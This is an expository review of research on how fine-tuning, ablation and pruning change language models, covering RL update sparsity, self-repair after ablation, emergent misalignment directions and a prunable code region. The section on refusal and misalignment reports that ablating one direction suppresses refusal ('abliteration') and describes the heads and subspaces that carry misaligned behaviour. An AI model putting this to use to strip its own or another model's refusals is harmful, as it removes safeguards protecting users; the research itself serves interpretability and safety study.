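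Reinforcement learning changed weights scattered fairly evenly over nearly all the weight matrices, and the updates had almost the highest rank possible. A matrix can have few non-zero entries and still have full rank, as when only its diagonal is filled. A LoRA update, by contrast, is dense but low in rank.

The number of weights that fine-tuning changes may depend more on the kind of data than on the method. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged in one case, whereas DPO on text unlike what the model would have written left only 7% to 8% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a model needs little change to learn from text to which it already assigns a high probability.

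The measured share of unchanged weights depends on the test used to detect a change. These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the number. Mukherjee and colleagues treated any difference up to 0.00001 as no change. But a weight of 0.001 can move to the next value in the format by changing by less than 0.000008, so their test would miss that change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a test that allows for the size of each weight. They still found that reinforcement learning left more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning did: 36% to 92%, against 0.6% to 18.8%. The lower end of the range for reinforcement learning is about half of what it was under the earlier test.

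Much of the remaining sparsity is due to rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that an update smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight is rounded away in bfloat16. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. If each step moves it by 0.000003, a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, that takes about 26 steps in the same direction, and the steps only add up in a more precise copy of the weights. Reinforcement learning becomes unstable at much higher learning rates, so developers use rates at which most updates are lost to rounding. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

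The visible changes still fall in similar places from run to run. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting point on different data. In a typical layer, the weights that changed in both of two runs made up about 58% of those that changed in either, compared with about 43% expected by chance. Rounding alone could produce some of this overlap, because all five runs started with the same large weights, and large weights need larger updates for a change to survive rounding. To avoid this problem, Zhu and colleagues also measured how far training rotated the directions along which each weight matrix most strongly amplifies its input. Reinforcement learning rotated these directions less than supervised fine-tuning did, so it seems to leave more of the pretrained structure in place.

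*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better on earlier tasks than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, when both performed equally well on a new task. The amount of forgetting increased with how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from those of the original model. This shift seems a better guide to forgetting than the number of changed weights, which depends heavily on rounding. But performance on an earlier task can drop either because the model has lost the ability or because fine-tuning has added a wrapper that hides it. Telling these apart would take probes or reverse fine-tuning of the kind that Jain and colleagues used.

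### Where in the network the changes occur

Engineers often assume that fine-tuning mostly changes the last layers, and sometimes freeze the early ones to save computation. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested this assumption in 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion weights. Billa recorded activations at seven depths on the same 290 inputs before and after fine-tuning, rotated one set to match the other as closely as possible, and measured the remaining difference. In 189 of 190 ordinary training runs, the difference grew towards the output, though how steeply depended on the model's design. On a related measure, the final layer accounted for about 41% of the total change in BERT-base and 98% in GPT-2.

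The last layers may change most simply because they receive larger updates. Billa therefore repeated some runs while rescaling the updates after every step, so that each layer's weights changed by the same proportion. If unequal updates were the whole explanation, the slope should have disappeared. For ordinary next-token training, it did so in one small model but not in others:

| Model | Slope in ordinary training | Slope with equal updates |
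| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 |

In GPT-2 and OPT, the MLP layer works on the result of the attention module, as in the two-step arithmetic given earlier for a transformer layer. In CodeGen and Pythia, the attention module and the MLP layer read the same state at the same time. This difference alone doesn't explain the results, because when Billa tried larger models, Pythia had a clear slope with equal updates (0.265 at 1.4 billion weights) and OPT had a weaker one (0.099 at 1.3 billion). Size matters as well as design, and there are too few models here to separate their effects.

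Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed a similar fraction of the weights at nearly every depth, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports the same for models with seven billion weights. Unlike reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning also changed the output layer significantly.

The two kinds of measurement need not conflict, because activations late in the residual stream carry the effects of changes in all the earlier layers. Even if fine-tuning altered each layer's weights equally, the differences in activations could build up and look largest at the end. A large change in a late layer's activations therefore does not show that the responsible weights are in that layer. This accumulation could also explain part of the slope that remained in Billa's runs with equal updates. Those runs did not include instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback,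 so they provide little direct evidence about how chat models get their final behaviour.

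## Ablating heads, layers and directions

Ablating a component is a more direct test of whether it produces a behaviour than comparing activations before and after fine-tuning, which doesn't show which components are responsible. But the result depends on what replaces the component and on how later components respond.

### What to put in a component's place

Let c(p) be the output of a unit, an attention head or a whole layer on the input p. Three kinds of ablation replace it with different values:

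zero ablation: 0

mean ablation: the average of c over a set of reference inputs

resample ablation: c(q), where q is some other input

The small network from the first section shows how much the choice matters. Its correct answers are (3, 1) for the input (1, 1) and (1, 3) for the input (1, −1). Ablating either input unit gives these pairs of answers:

| Ablated unit | Zero | Mean | Resample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
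| First input unit | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | (3, 1) and (1, 3) |
| Second input unit | (2, 2) and (2, 2) | (2, 2) and (2, 2) | (1, 3) and (3, 1) |

The first unit always has the value 1. The network needs that value, so zero ablation ruins both answers. Mean and resample ablation do no harm because the value is the same for every input, so they leave it unchanged. The second unit distinguishes the inputs. Mean ablation removes that information, and resample ablation replaces it with the wrong information, which swaps the answers. Zero ablation therefore tests whether a network needs a component's output at all, mean ablation tests whether it needs the variation in that output, and resample ablation tests whether the answer follows the information the component carries about this particular input.

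All three can push a network into states that never occurred in training. Zero may be far from anything the component normally produces. An average can also be a value the component never produces. The second unit, for example, is always 1 or −1, but its average is 0. A resampled value is one the component does produce, but it comes from a different input than the one the rest of the network is processing.

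Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured one such disturbance, a change in the length of the residual stream. Before the output layer, a transformer divides the stream by a factor proportional to its length, a step called LayerNorm in many models. They ablated one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, and looked at the 2% of tokens where that head contributed most to the correct prediction. Zero ablation shortened the stream on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. Zero-ablating another head in the same model sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though that head had been supporting the token.

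Directional ablation removes one direction from an activation vector x and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. For a vector r of length 1, the new activations are

x′ = x − (x·r)r

If an activation is x = (5, 0) and the direction to remove is r = (0.6, 0.8), then x·r = 3. Subtracting 3r, which is (1.8, 2.4), leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along r. Removing a direction tests whether a behaviour depends on one pattern across many units, so it suits distributed representations, where deleting any single unit may reveal little. Like zero ablation, it creates an unusual state if activations normally have a sizeable component along r.

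### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

The output layer gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. Since the residual stream is a sum, each component adds its own share to every logit, as long as the scaling factor stays fixed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used this to separate two effects of an ablation:

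direct effect = the change in the logit when every other component keeps its original output

total effect = the change in the logit when later components recompute their outputs

One might expect the total effect to be the larger of the two, because an ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also disrupt later components that use it. When the loss turns out smaller than the direct effect, later components must have made up the difference. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair accordingly:

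self-repair = total effect − direct effect

If a head contributes 2.0 to the logit of the correct token and its replacement contributes nothing, the direct effect of the ablation is −2.0. If the logit falls by only 0.8, the total effect is −0.8 and self-repair is −0.8 − (−2.0) = 1.2, so later components have compensated for 60% of the direct effect. The self-repair figure also depends on the replacement. If a resampled output contributed 0.5 and the logit still fell by 0.8, the direct effect would be −1.5 and self-repair would be 0.7.

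Self-repair can also be negative. If the logit fell by 2.6 instead, the result would be −0.6, meaning later components worked less well without the head's output. The measure is a net figure, so a value of 1.2 could also come from 1.8 of compensation and 0.6 of disruption.

### How much language models repair

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer Chinchilla language model with seven billion weights. They gave it 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays, and ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect.

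"The Hydra Effect" found that ablating attention layer 18 on one prompt made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers barely changed. The effect is named after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The paper also found that late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the leading token, and lower it less once an attention layer that supports the token is ablated.

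The compensation was partial and was strongest in the middle layers, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, it was almost proportional to the direct effect, with a straight line explaining 92% of the variance. Early layers had almost no direct effect, but ablating them did a lot of damage because so much later computation depended on them.

Self-repair doesn't require dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that a network learns not to rely on any one of them. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes self-repair, but the Chinchilla model showed it after training without dropout or anything similar. Dropout might still strengthen self-repair in other models.

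Results from factual prompts and whole-layer ablations might not generalise, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary pretraining text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely, even for the same head. Later components compensated for little of the head's lost contribution on some tokens and overcompensated on others, where the prediction improved without the head. The 70% figure is an average for one model and one kind of prompt, so it can't serve as a general correction for ablation results.

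### Where the compensation comes from

Some of the repair involves no response from any head or neuron. If an ablation shortens the residual stream, the model divides it by a smaller factor, and everything left in it counts for more. Let S be the scaling factor before the ablation and S′ the factor afterwards. When nothing else responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

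Suppose the original logit is 20, the head contributes 2.0 and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.4 − 2.04 = −1.64 rather than −2.0, so the 2% shift in scaling makes up 0.36. Across many layers, rescaling compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although Rushing and Nanda consider this figure only a rough indication. Rescaling is also a weak kind of repair, because it multiplies all the logits by about the same factor and so can't make the correct token the top prediction again once another token has a higher logit.

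A second source of self-repair is that later components stop suppressing a signal once it is removed. Suppose one head adds 2.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1.4. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.6 and self-repair is 1.4. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this effect. For one head in Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most active on more than 16% of tokens.

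Other heads may also contribute more after an ablation. The standard example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Retrieval heads copy the right name from earlier in the sentence, copy-suppression heads push its logit back down, and backup heads do more of the copying when the usual retrieval heads are missing. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated these responses exactly:

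harm = deficit − release − backup − normalisation

The deficit is the total direct contribution of the ablated heads, and the harm is how much of its preference for Mary over John the model actually loses. Release is the reduction in suppression, backup is the net response of all other heads and MLP layers, and normalisation is the effect of rescaling. When Gupta and colleagues removed the ten most important retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, the model compensated for 0.97 logits of the deficit. Backup accounted for 0.51 logits of this, release for 0.32 and normalisation for 0.14.

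#### A reaction to damage, or normal operation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that compensate for an ablation are only doing what they do in the intact model, not reacting to damage as the term "self-repair" suggests. They studied four instruction-tuned models that judged statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They moved these core neurons' activations in steps from the usual value for a statement towards the value for its opposite, instead of deleting the neurons.

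They described each step by a dose λ, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 halfway and −1 when the neuron has the value for the opposite verdict. If a backup component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat until λ fell below some threshold. In fact, the contribution of most later components was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = b + γλ

Here γ is the component's sensitivity to the core signal, and b is its contribution at the halfway point. Of the 81 downstream directions that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they contributed more to the right verdict as the core signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range.

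The dose also shows a problem with ordinary ablation. Suppose a core neuron has the value 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one. The midpoint is 2, and zero is twice as far from it as either value. For the true statement, zero ablation therefore has a dose of −2, which pushes the signal past the value for "false" instead of removing it. For the false statement, it has a dose of +2 and exaggerates the correct signal, so averaging the two results would combine opposite interventions.

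The straight lines are good evidence against a threshold, but they don't show that every compensating component opposed the signal before it was weakened. A component with b = −γ contributes nothing when λ = 1 and gradually more as the signal weakens, as one would expect of a backup head. Many of the directions that Ahmad and colleagues studied did oppose the right verdict in the intact model, but the main experiments covered only one task, with the answer read at one position.

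Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked, whereas Rushing and Nanda found a much larger share after removing heads. The results don't contradict each other, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped one natural value for another, which need not reduce the norm of the residual stream.

To find backup heads that ordinary ablation misses, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how much more harm ablating a head does once the primary heads are gone. To check this measure, the researchers ablated the primary heads and then also prevented each candidate head from responding. The extra harm from blocking the response correlated positively with the measure in 11 of 12 test cases. The cases included induction heads, which continue repeated sequences and which Rushing and Nanda had informally thought were not subject to self-repair.

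It is unclear why training produces compensation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may sometimes break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can do without it. Rushing and Nanda consider whether each layer improves a running guess at the next token, so that when an earlier layer improves the guess less, a later one has more to correct. This would also produce the gradual response that Ahmad and colleagues observed, although Rushing and Nanda note that many computations in a transformer don't seem to work this way.

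### How model size and instruction tuning affect repair

Larger models have more heads, so one might expect them to repair themselves better. Gupta and colleagues found the opposite on the name task. They used six Pythia models that had trained on the same data in the same order, and adjusted each ablation to remove a similar direct contribution of about 0.8 logits:

| Model size (weights) | Deficit | Harm at the output |
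| --- | --- | --- |
| 410 million | 0.797 | −0.067 |
| 1 billion | 0.795 | −0.226 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.756 | −0.027 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.888 | 0.476 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.829 | 0.561 |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.581 |

The ablation slightly increased the preference for the right name in the three smaller models. In the three larger ones, it reduced that preference by more than half of the removed contribution. This is partly because the small models suppressed the right name more strongly before the ablation, by about 1.1 logits at 410 million weights compared with 0.2 at 12 billion, so the ablation could reduce that suppression by more.

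Backup heads still mattered in the largest model. When Gupta and colleagues held selected backup heads at their original outputs, the harm rose from 0.581 to 0.878. But the other heads' responses had little combined effect, perhaps because some cancelled each other out. These results come from one task, built from 30 sentence templates.

To find out whether fine-tuning creates self-repair, Ahmad and colleagues repeated their experiment on the base versions of their four models. The components they compared responded in the same way before instruction tuning, so it had not created the response. It did change how large the response was relative to the damage. The table shows how much of the lost preference for the right verdict these components restored in three of the model families:

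| Model family | Base model | After instruction tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral-7B | 24–25% | 8–11% |

After fine-tuning, the compensation in Qwen and Mistral grew in absolute terms, but the preference for the right verdict grew much more, about sevenfold in Mistral. Ablating the same neurons therefore left a larger share of the damage unrepaired in the tuned models. This is some of the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can change how a model responds to an ablation without changing which components are involved. The comparison had only one base model and one tuned model per family, so it doesn't show whether the order of the training stages matters.

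### Directions for refusal and misalignment

A behaviour that developers add in fine-tuning can depend heavily on a single direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that ablating one direction suppressed refusal in 13 chat models. Young also compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that the effect varied by pair and method, and did not consistently rise or fall from the older model to the newer one.

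Emergent misalignment is harder to explain because the behaviour spreads far beyond the training data. For instance, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) asked whether this spread depends on something already in the model before fine-tuning.

Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and took the difference between the activations. The main directions of this difference formed a small subspace that overlapped strongly across four subject areas, with a score of 0.513 against less than 0.001 expected by chance. Nadaf then ablated the subspace either throughout fine-tuning or only afterwards, while the fine-tuned model was answering.

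Without ablation, 27.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. Ablating the subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced this to zero, while ablating a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Ablating the subspace only after fine-tuning removed just 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). These directions seem to have been necessary for the model to learn the misaligned behaviour, but it could still show much of that behaviour without them. Either the finished model can also produce the behaviour through other directions, or the later ablation was too weak to fully block the subspace's contribution.

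The model fine-tuned under ablation also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0. This may be because giving reckless advice in one field is part of the broader disposition that the ablation prevented. But the score came from the same judgements of alignment as the main result, so it would have fallen with any general improvement in alignment. Nadaf did not separately test whether the ablation had removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all.

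Editing the weights afterwards worked even less well. Only 0.3% of the weight update, measured by size, lay in the subspace, and subtracting that part did not reduce misalignment. Another edit was meant to stop the weights from writing into the subspace, but about 97% of the direction remained when Nadaf measured it again. These edits used the same method to translate activation directions into weight changes, so a better method might still succeed. The result does show that finding a direction in the activations isn't enough to identify which weights to change.

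#### Restoring a few heads

Ablation can also replace a component's output with the value it would have had before fine-tuning, which isolates what fine-tuning contributed. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, did this in three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each model, they found the five attention heads that moved its activations most towards a misalignment direction, and replaced their outputs with those of the original model. As a control, they did the same with random heads from the same layers. The share of misaligned answers changed as follows:

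| Fine-tuning data | No replacement | Five selected heads | Random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Dangerous sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers were at least as coherent as before. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only nine prompts with 16 answers each, but in all three models, ablating the selected heads reduced misalignment more than ablating any of the ten random sets. Some misalignment remained in every model, with the most in the medical model.

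The replacement outputs came from a complete run of the original model, so they also undid the effects of changes in earlier layers on the heads' inputs. The result therefore does not show that fine-tuning changed these heads, which may mainly pass on a change made elsewhere. This fits the distributed changes that Yang and colleagues found after preference training better than it fits a small wrapper in one place.

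### Whether a misalignment direction carries over to other models

Haseeb and Tahir selected five heads from 368 candidates in each model, and three of the five were the same in all the models. They also exchanged the outputs of these three heads between models and measured the preference for misaligned over aligned answers. On average, another model's outputs recovered between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own. Nadaf likewise found that three models fine-tuned on the same kinds of advice had shifted their activations in nearly the same direction. The similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight updates.

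All six of these models had learned from bad advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, included models fine-tuned on computer code and got a different result. They measured the cosine similarity between misalignment directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles:

| Model | Fine-tuning datasets compared | Average similarity |
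| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

The last row suggests that the format of the data matters as well as its content, and the ablation results are consistent with this. In the Olmo model fine-tuned on medical advice, ablating the model's own misalignment direction reduced misalignment, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model increased it. A direction that produces misalignment in one model can therefore reduce it in another that started from the same weights, perhaps because the direction also carries something that holds the behaviour back.

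Nadaf's results seem to conflict with this, because code was one of the four subject areas that shared a subspace. But Nadaf compared how a single model represents reckless speakers before any harmful fine-tuning, whereas Li and colleagues compared what fine-tuning had changed. A model can have a general representation of recklessness that training on insecure code uses only a little. The models Nadaf fine-tuned on insecure code rarely gave misaligned answers, which fits this explanation.

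Li and colleagues could also use the original model's activations to predict where misalignment would appear after fine-tuning. Prompts whose activations were closer to those of the fine-tuning data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If misalignment spreads outwards from the fine-tuning data, a direction measured in one fine-tuned model should transfer best to models whose fine-tuning data had similar activations.

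Some directions also work in models with a different design from the one they came from. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested transfer between four model families, with random and orthogonal directions as controls. Directions from Gemma and Qwen reduced misalignment in other families. Directions from other families affected Llama, but Llama's own had little effect on the others. Gemma's directions transferred even though Gemma had shown the weakest misaligned behaviour of the four, so a model's behaviour did not reliably predict how well its direction would transfer.

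## Pruning weights and finding where a skill sits

Nadaf's unsuccessful weight edits showed that a direction in the activations does not identify the weights that produce a behaviour. Pruning acts on the weights themselves. Engineers who want a smaller model score every weight and delete those with the lowest scores. Researchers looking for a skill instead score the weights on examples of that skill and delete those with the highest scores. In both cases, the result depends on how well the score estimates what each weight contributes.

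### Three ways to score a weight

Magnitude pruning, the oldest of the three methods, deletes the weights closest to zero. But a small weight can matter a lot if the activation it multiplies is large, and a few activations in large language models are about 100 times the usual size. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore introduced Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input. A slightly earlier method, which Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, proposed, also considers how far the other inputs can make up for a deleted weight. For a weight w on input j, the scores are

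magnitude: |w|

Wanda: |w| × ‖xⱼ‖

SparseGPT: w² / [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

The last two need sample texts, typically 128 passages. Running the model on them gives a list of values for each input, and ‖xⱼ‖ is the Euclidean norm of input j's list. The matrix H holds the dot product of every pair of lists, with a small constant added to the diagonal. SparseGPT uses input j's diagonal entry in the inverse of H.

A row of four weights, all feeding the same output, shows how the first two rules can disagree:

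| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Size of input | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Magnitude score | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Wanda score | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

To remove half the row, magnitude pruning deletes the weights 2 and 1, whereas Wanda deletes 3 and 4. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the squared error in the output is the sum of the squared Wanda scores of the deleted weights. This error is 36 + 64 = 100 for magnitude pruning and 9 + 16 = 25 for Wanda.

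With uncorrelated inputs and no added constant, SparseGPT's score is the square of Wanda's. This no longer holds when inputs are correlated. Suppose the first two inputs have a dot product of 0.8, and only the first weight is removed. The second input can supply much of what the first one did, so SparseGPT raises the second weight from 4 to 6.4, which reduces the squared error from 9 to 3.24. To save time, the algorithm works through the inputs in order and adjusts only the weights it hasn't reached yet.

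Wanda makes no such adjustments. It also compares weights only within a row, so every output loses the same share of its weights. At 50% sparsity in LLaMA-7B, Sun and colleagues found that comparing within rows worked better than ranking all the weights in a layer together, even for magnitude pruning.

A large input does not always carry much information. In *The Sparsity Whisperer*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) replaced the size of an input in the pruning score with how much it varies between pairs of sample positions. A weight on an input that never changes then scores zero, however large the input is. Deleting such a weight still shifts the output by a constant amount, so the distinction resembles the one between zero and mean ablation. When they applied the same idea to SparseGPT, preserving only the differences could be unstable, so they mixed in 1% of the original H. Their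 methods improved on Wanda and SparseGPT most at high sparsity.

### Single weights and whole components

These methods are usually unstructured, which means they delete the individual weights with the lowest scores. Structured pruning deletes whole rows, columns, attention heads or layers, which makes the matrices smaller but leaves far fewer options for what to delete. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh note that deleting weights in large blocks is known to be much harder than deleting them one by one.

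In *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models*, Nema, Kadiyala and Krishnamurthy (2026) could not apply their head-pruning method to three of four models because those models fuse the weights of different heads. The method ruined the fourth model. Unstructured pruning worked better but saved neither memory nor time on an ordinary processor, because standard software stores and multiplies the zeroed weights like any others.

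A compromise called 2:4 sparsity deletes two of every four consecutive weights, as in the example above. Some NVIDIA chips can run networks with this pattern faster, and Sun and colleagues measured a 1.24-fold speed-up for LLaMA-7B as a whole. They also found that restricting Wanda to the pattern did more damage than letting it delete weights anywhere in each row.

### When general performance starts to fall

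Researchers usually measure this damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. Lower is better. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) gives these values on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Method | 50% sparsity | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Wanda | 12.99 | 31.23 | 146.1 | 2,287 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SparseGPT | 12.26 | 22.61 | 68.92 | 268.7 |
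| Llama-2-7B | Wanda | 6.92 | 10.79 | 77.08 | 2,226 |
| Llama-2-7B | SparseGPT | 7.00 | 10.20 | 27.77 | 119.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | Wanda | 5.97 | 8.39 | 45.19 | 1,127 |
| Llama-2-13B | SparseGPT | 6.02 | 8.25 | 19.65 | 94.64 |

The intact 13-billion-weight model has a perplexity of 4.88, and pruning it to 50% sparsity with Wanda raises that by 22%. Between 60% and 70% sparsity, the damage becomes severe with both Wanda and SparseGPT, though SparseGPT's adjustments reduce it.

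Pruning harms reasoning sooner than one would expect from perplexity. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) deleted half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda. The model kept 84% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests of knowledge but only 40% on reasoning tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its score fell from 76.8% to 19.5%. The similarly sized Qwen-2.5-7B fell only from 86.7% to 75.8% after the same pruning. The models differ in both design and training, so the comparison can't show which made Qwen more robust.

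It is harder to say at what sparsity reasoning starts to decline, because the results are too noisy. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026), raising Wanda's sparsity from 10% to 20% in a Llama 3 model barely changed its perplexity (8.37 to 8.70). Its accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 68.7% to 43.9%, but its GSM8K score rose from 59.5% to 72.1%.

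Smaller models tend to tolerate less pruning. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Wanda pruning removed half the weights from one of the matrices in each MLP layer of three Qwen models. Average scores on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 40.2% to 39.4% in the model with seven billion weights, from 37.7% to 21.1% in the one with three billion, and from 10.4% to 1.9% in the one with half a billion.

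Magnitude pruning reaches its limit at much lower sparsity. In 2023, Frantar and Alistarh found that a model with 175 billion weights tolerated it only up to 10% sparsity and collapsed beyond 30%. In the smaller models that Nema and colleagues tested, the damage was mostly moderate at 30% and severe at 50%. Pruning Qwen2.5-7B to 50% sparsity raised its perplexity from about 12 to 1,090, but 200 steps of LoRA training on general text lowered it to 27. Such a short training run could hardly have taught the model language again, so the remaining weights must have kept most of what it needed.

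### A region for writing code

Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, looked for the weights that three instruction-tuned models need for programming. They scored each weight w as follows:

importance = Σ |w × (sum of the gradients of the error with respect to w)|

The inner sum covers the sample texts in one language, and the outer sum, Σ, covers all the languages. The product of weight and gradient estimates the effect of a deletion, and Jain and colleagues used the same estimate to find the neurons responsible for a wrapper.

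Many weights that matter for code also matter for language in general. Kum and colleagues therefore computed a second score from Wikipedia articles in six human languages and subtracted one set from the other:

region = top k% for code, minus any weights also in the top k% for general text

The code samples covered ten programming languages but not Python, because the test, HumanEval, consists of 164 Python problems. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and k = 0.5%, the region contained about 24 million weights, or about 0.3% of the model. The share is below 0.5% because the subtraction had removed some of the weights originally selected.

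Deleting any 24 million weights might damage a model, so as a matched control, Kum and colleagues deleted the same number of weights from each matrix, with a similar distribution of sizes but all from outside the region. The table shows the results for k = 0.5%. HellaSwag tests common sense by asking for the most plausible continuation of a text.

| Model | Deleted weights | HumanEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
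| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.8% | 81.5% | 78.6% | 8.29 |
| | Region | 0% | 18.0% | 68.4% | 15.25 |
| | Control | 59.8% | 74.5% | 77.8% | 9.43 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 38.4% | 54.0% | 82.4% | 6.26 |
| | Region | 0% | 32.0% | 80.8% | 7.84 |
| | Control | 32.3% | 39.0% | 80.4% | 6.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 48.8% | 68.5% | 69.2% | 13.28 |
| | Region | 0% | 55.5% | 67.4% | 21.47 |
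| | Control | 47.0% | 63.5% | 66.6% | 14.94 |

The contrast on HumanEval is strong evidence that the choice of weights mattered, rather than their number or size. But the region is not used only for code. In the largest model, deleting it also removed most of the model's ability to solve mathematics problems and nearly doubled perplexity. In Mistral, much of the loss in mathematics also occurred with the control, so that loss was less specific to the region.

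A model that scores zero on HumanEval may still have some knowledge of programming, because a program with a single mistake counts as a failure. Kum and colleagues tested the models without retraining them, so the results don't show how quickly the skill would come back.

### Why a region can outlast changes to the model

Users often modify a model after its release. To find out whether the region would then still work as a target, Kum and colleagues tested each model after three kinds of 4-bit quantisation and three kinds of pruning at 30% sparsity. For LoRA training, they took the region from a fully fine-tuned model and deleted it from a LoRA model with the same starting point and training data. This gave 21 cases.

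Deleting the original region reduced HumanEval scores to zero or nearly zero in almost every case. Deleting the matched controls left the models with 61% to 115% of their earlier scores. The pruning methods had already set at most about 3.5% of the region's weights to zero, so the earlier pruning does not explain the drop.

When Kum and colleagues then repeated the search on the modified models, it typically selected only about 60% of the original region again, and in one case only 22%. Repeating the search on an unmodified model with different sample texts recovered at least 92.7% of the region on average, so the choice of texts alone does not explain the low overlap.

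The region can stay effective because the search ranks weights by importance and applies a cut-off. Suppose six weights have importance scores of 10, 9, 5.2, 5.1, 5.0 and 4.9, and the region is the top four. Quantisation then changes the last four scores to 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2. A new search selects the first, second, fifth and sixth weights, so the two regions share only half their weights. The shared weights are the two most important, and the two that dropped out matter almost as much as before. Deleting the old region from the quantised model removes weights with a total importance of 28.9, compared with 29.3 for the new region.

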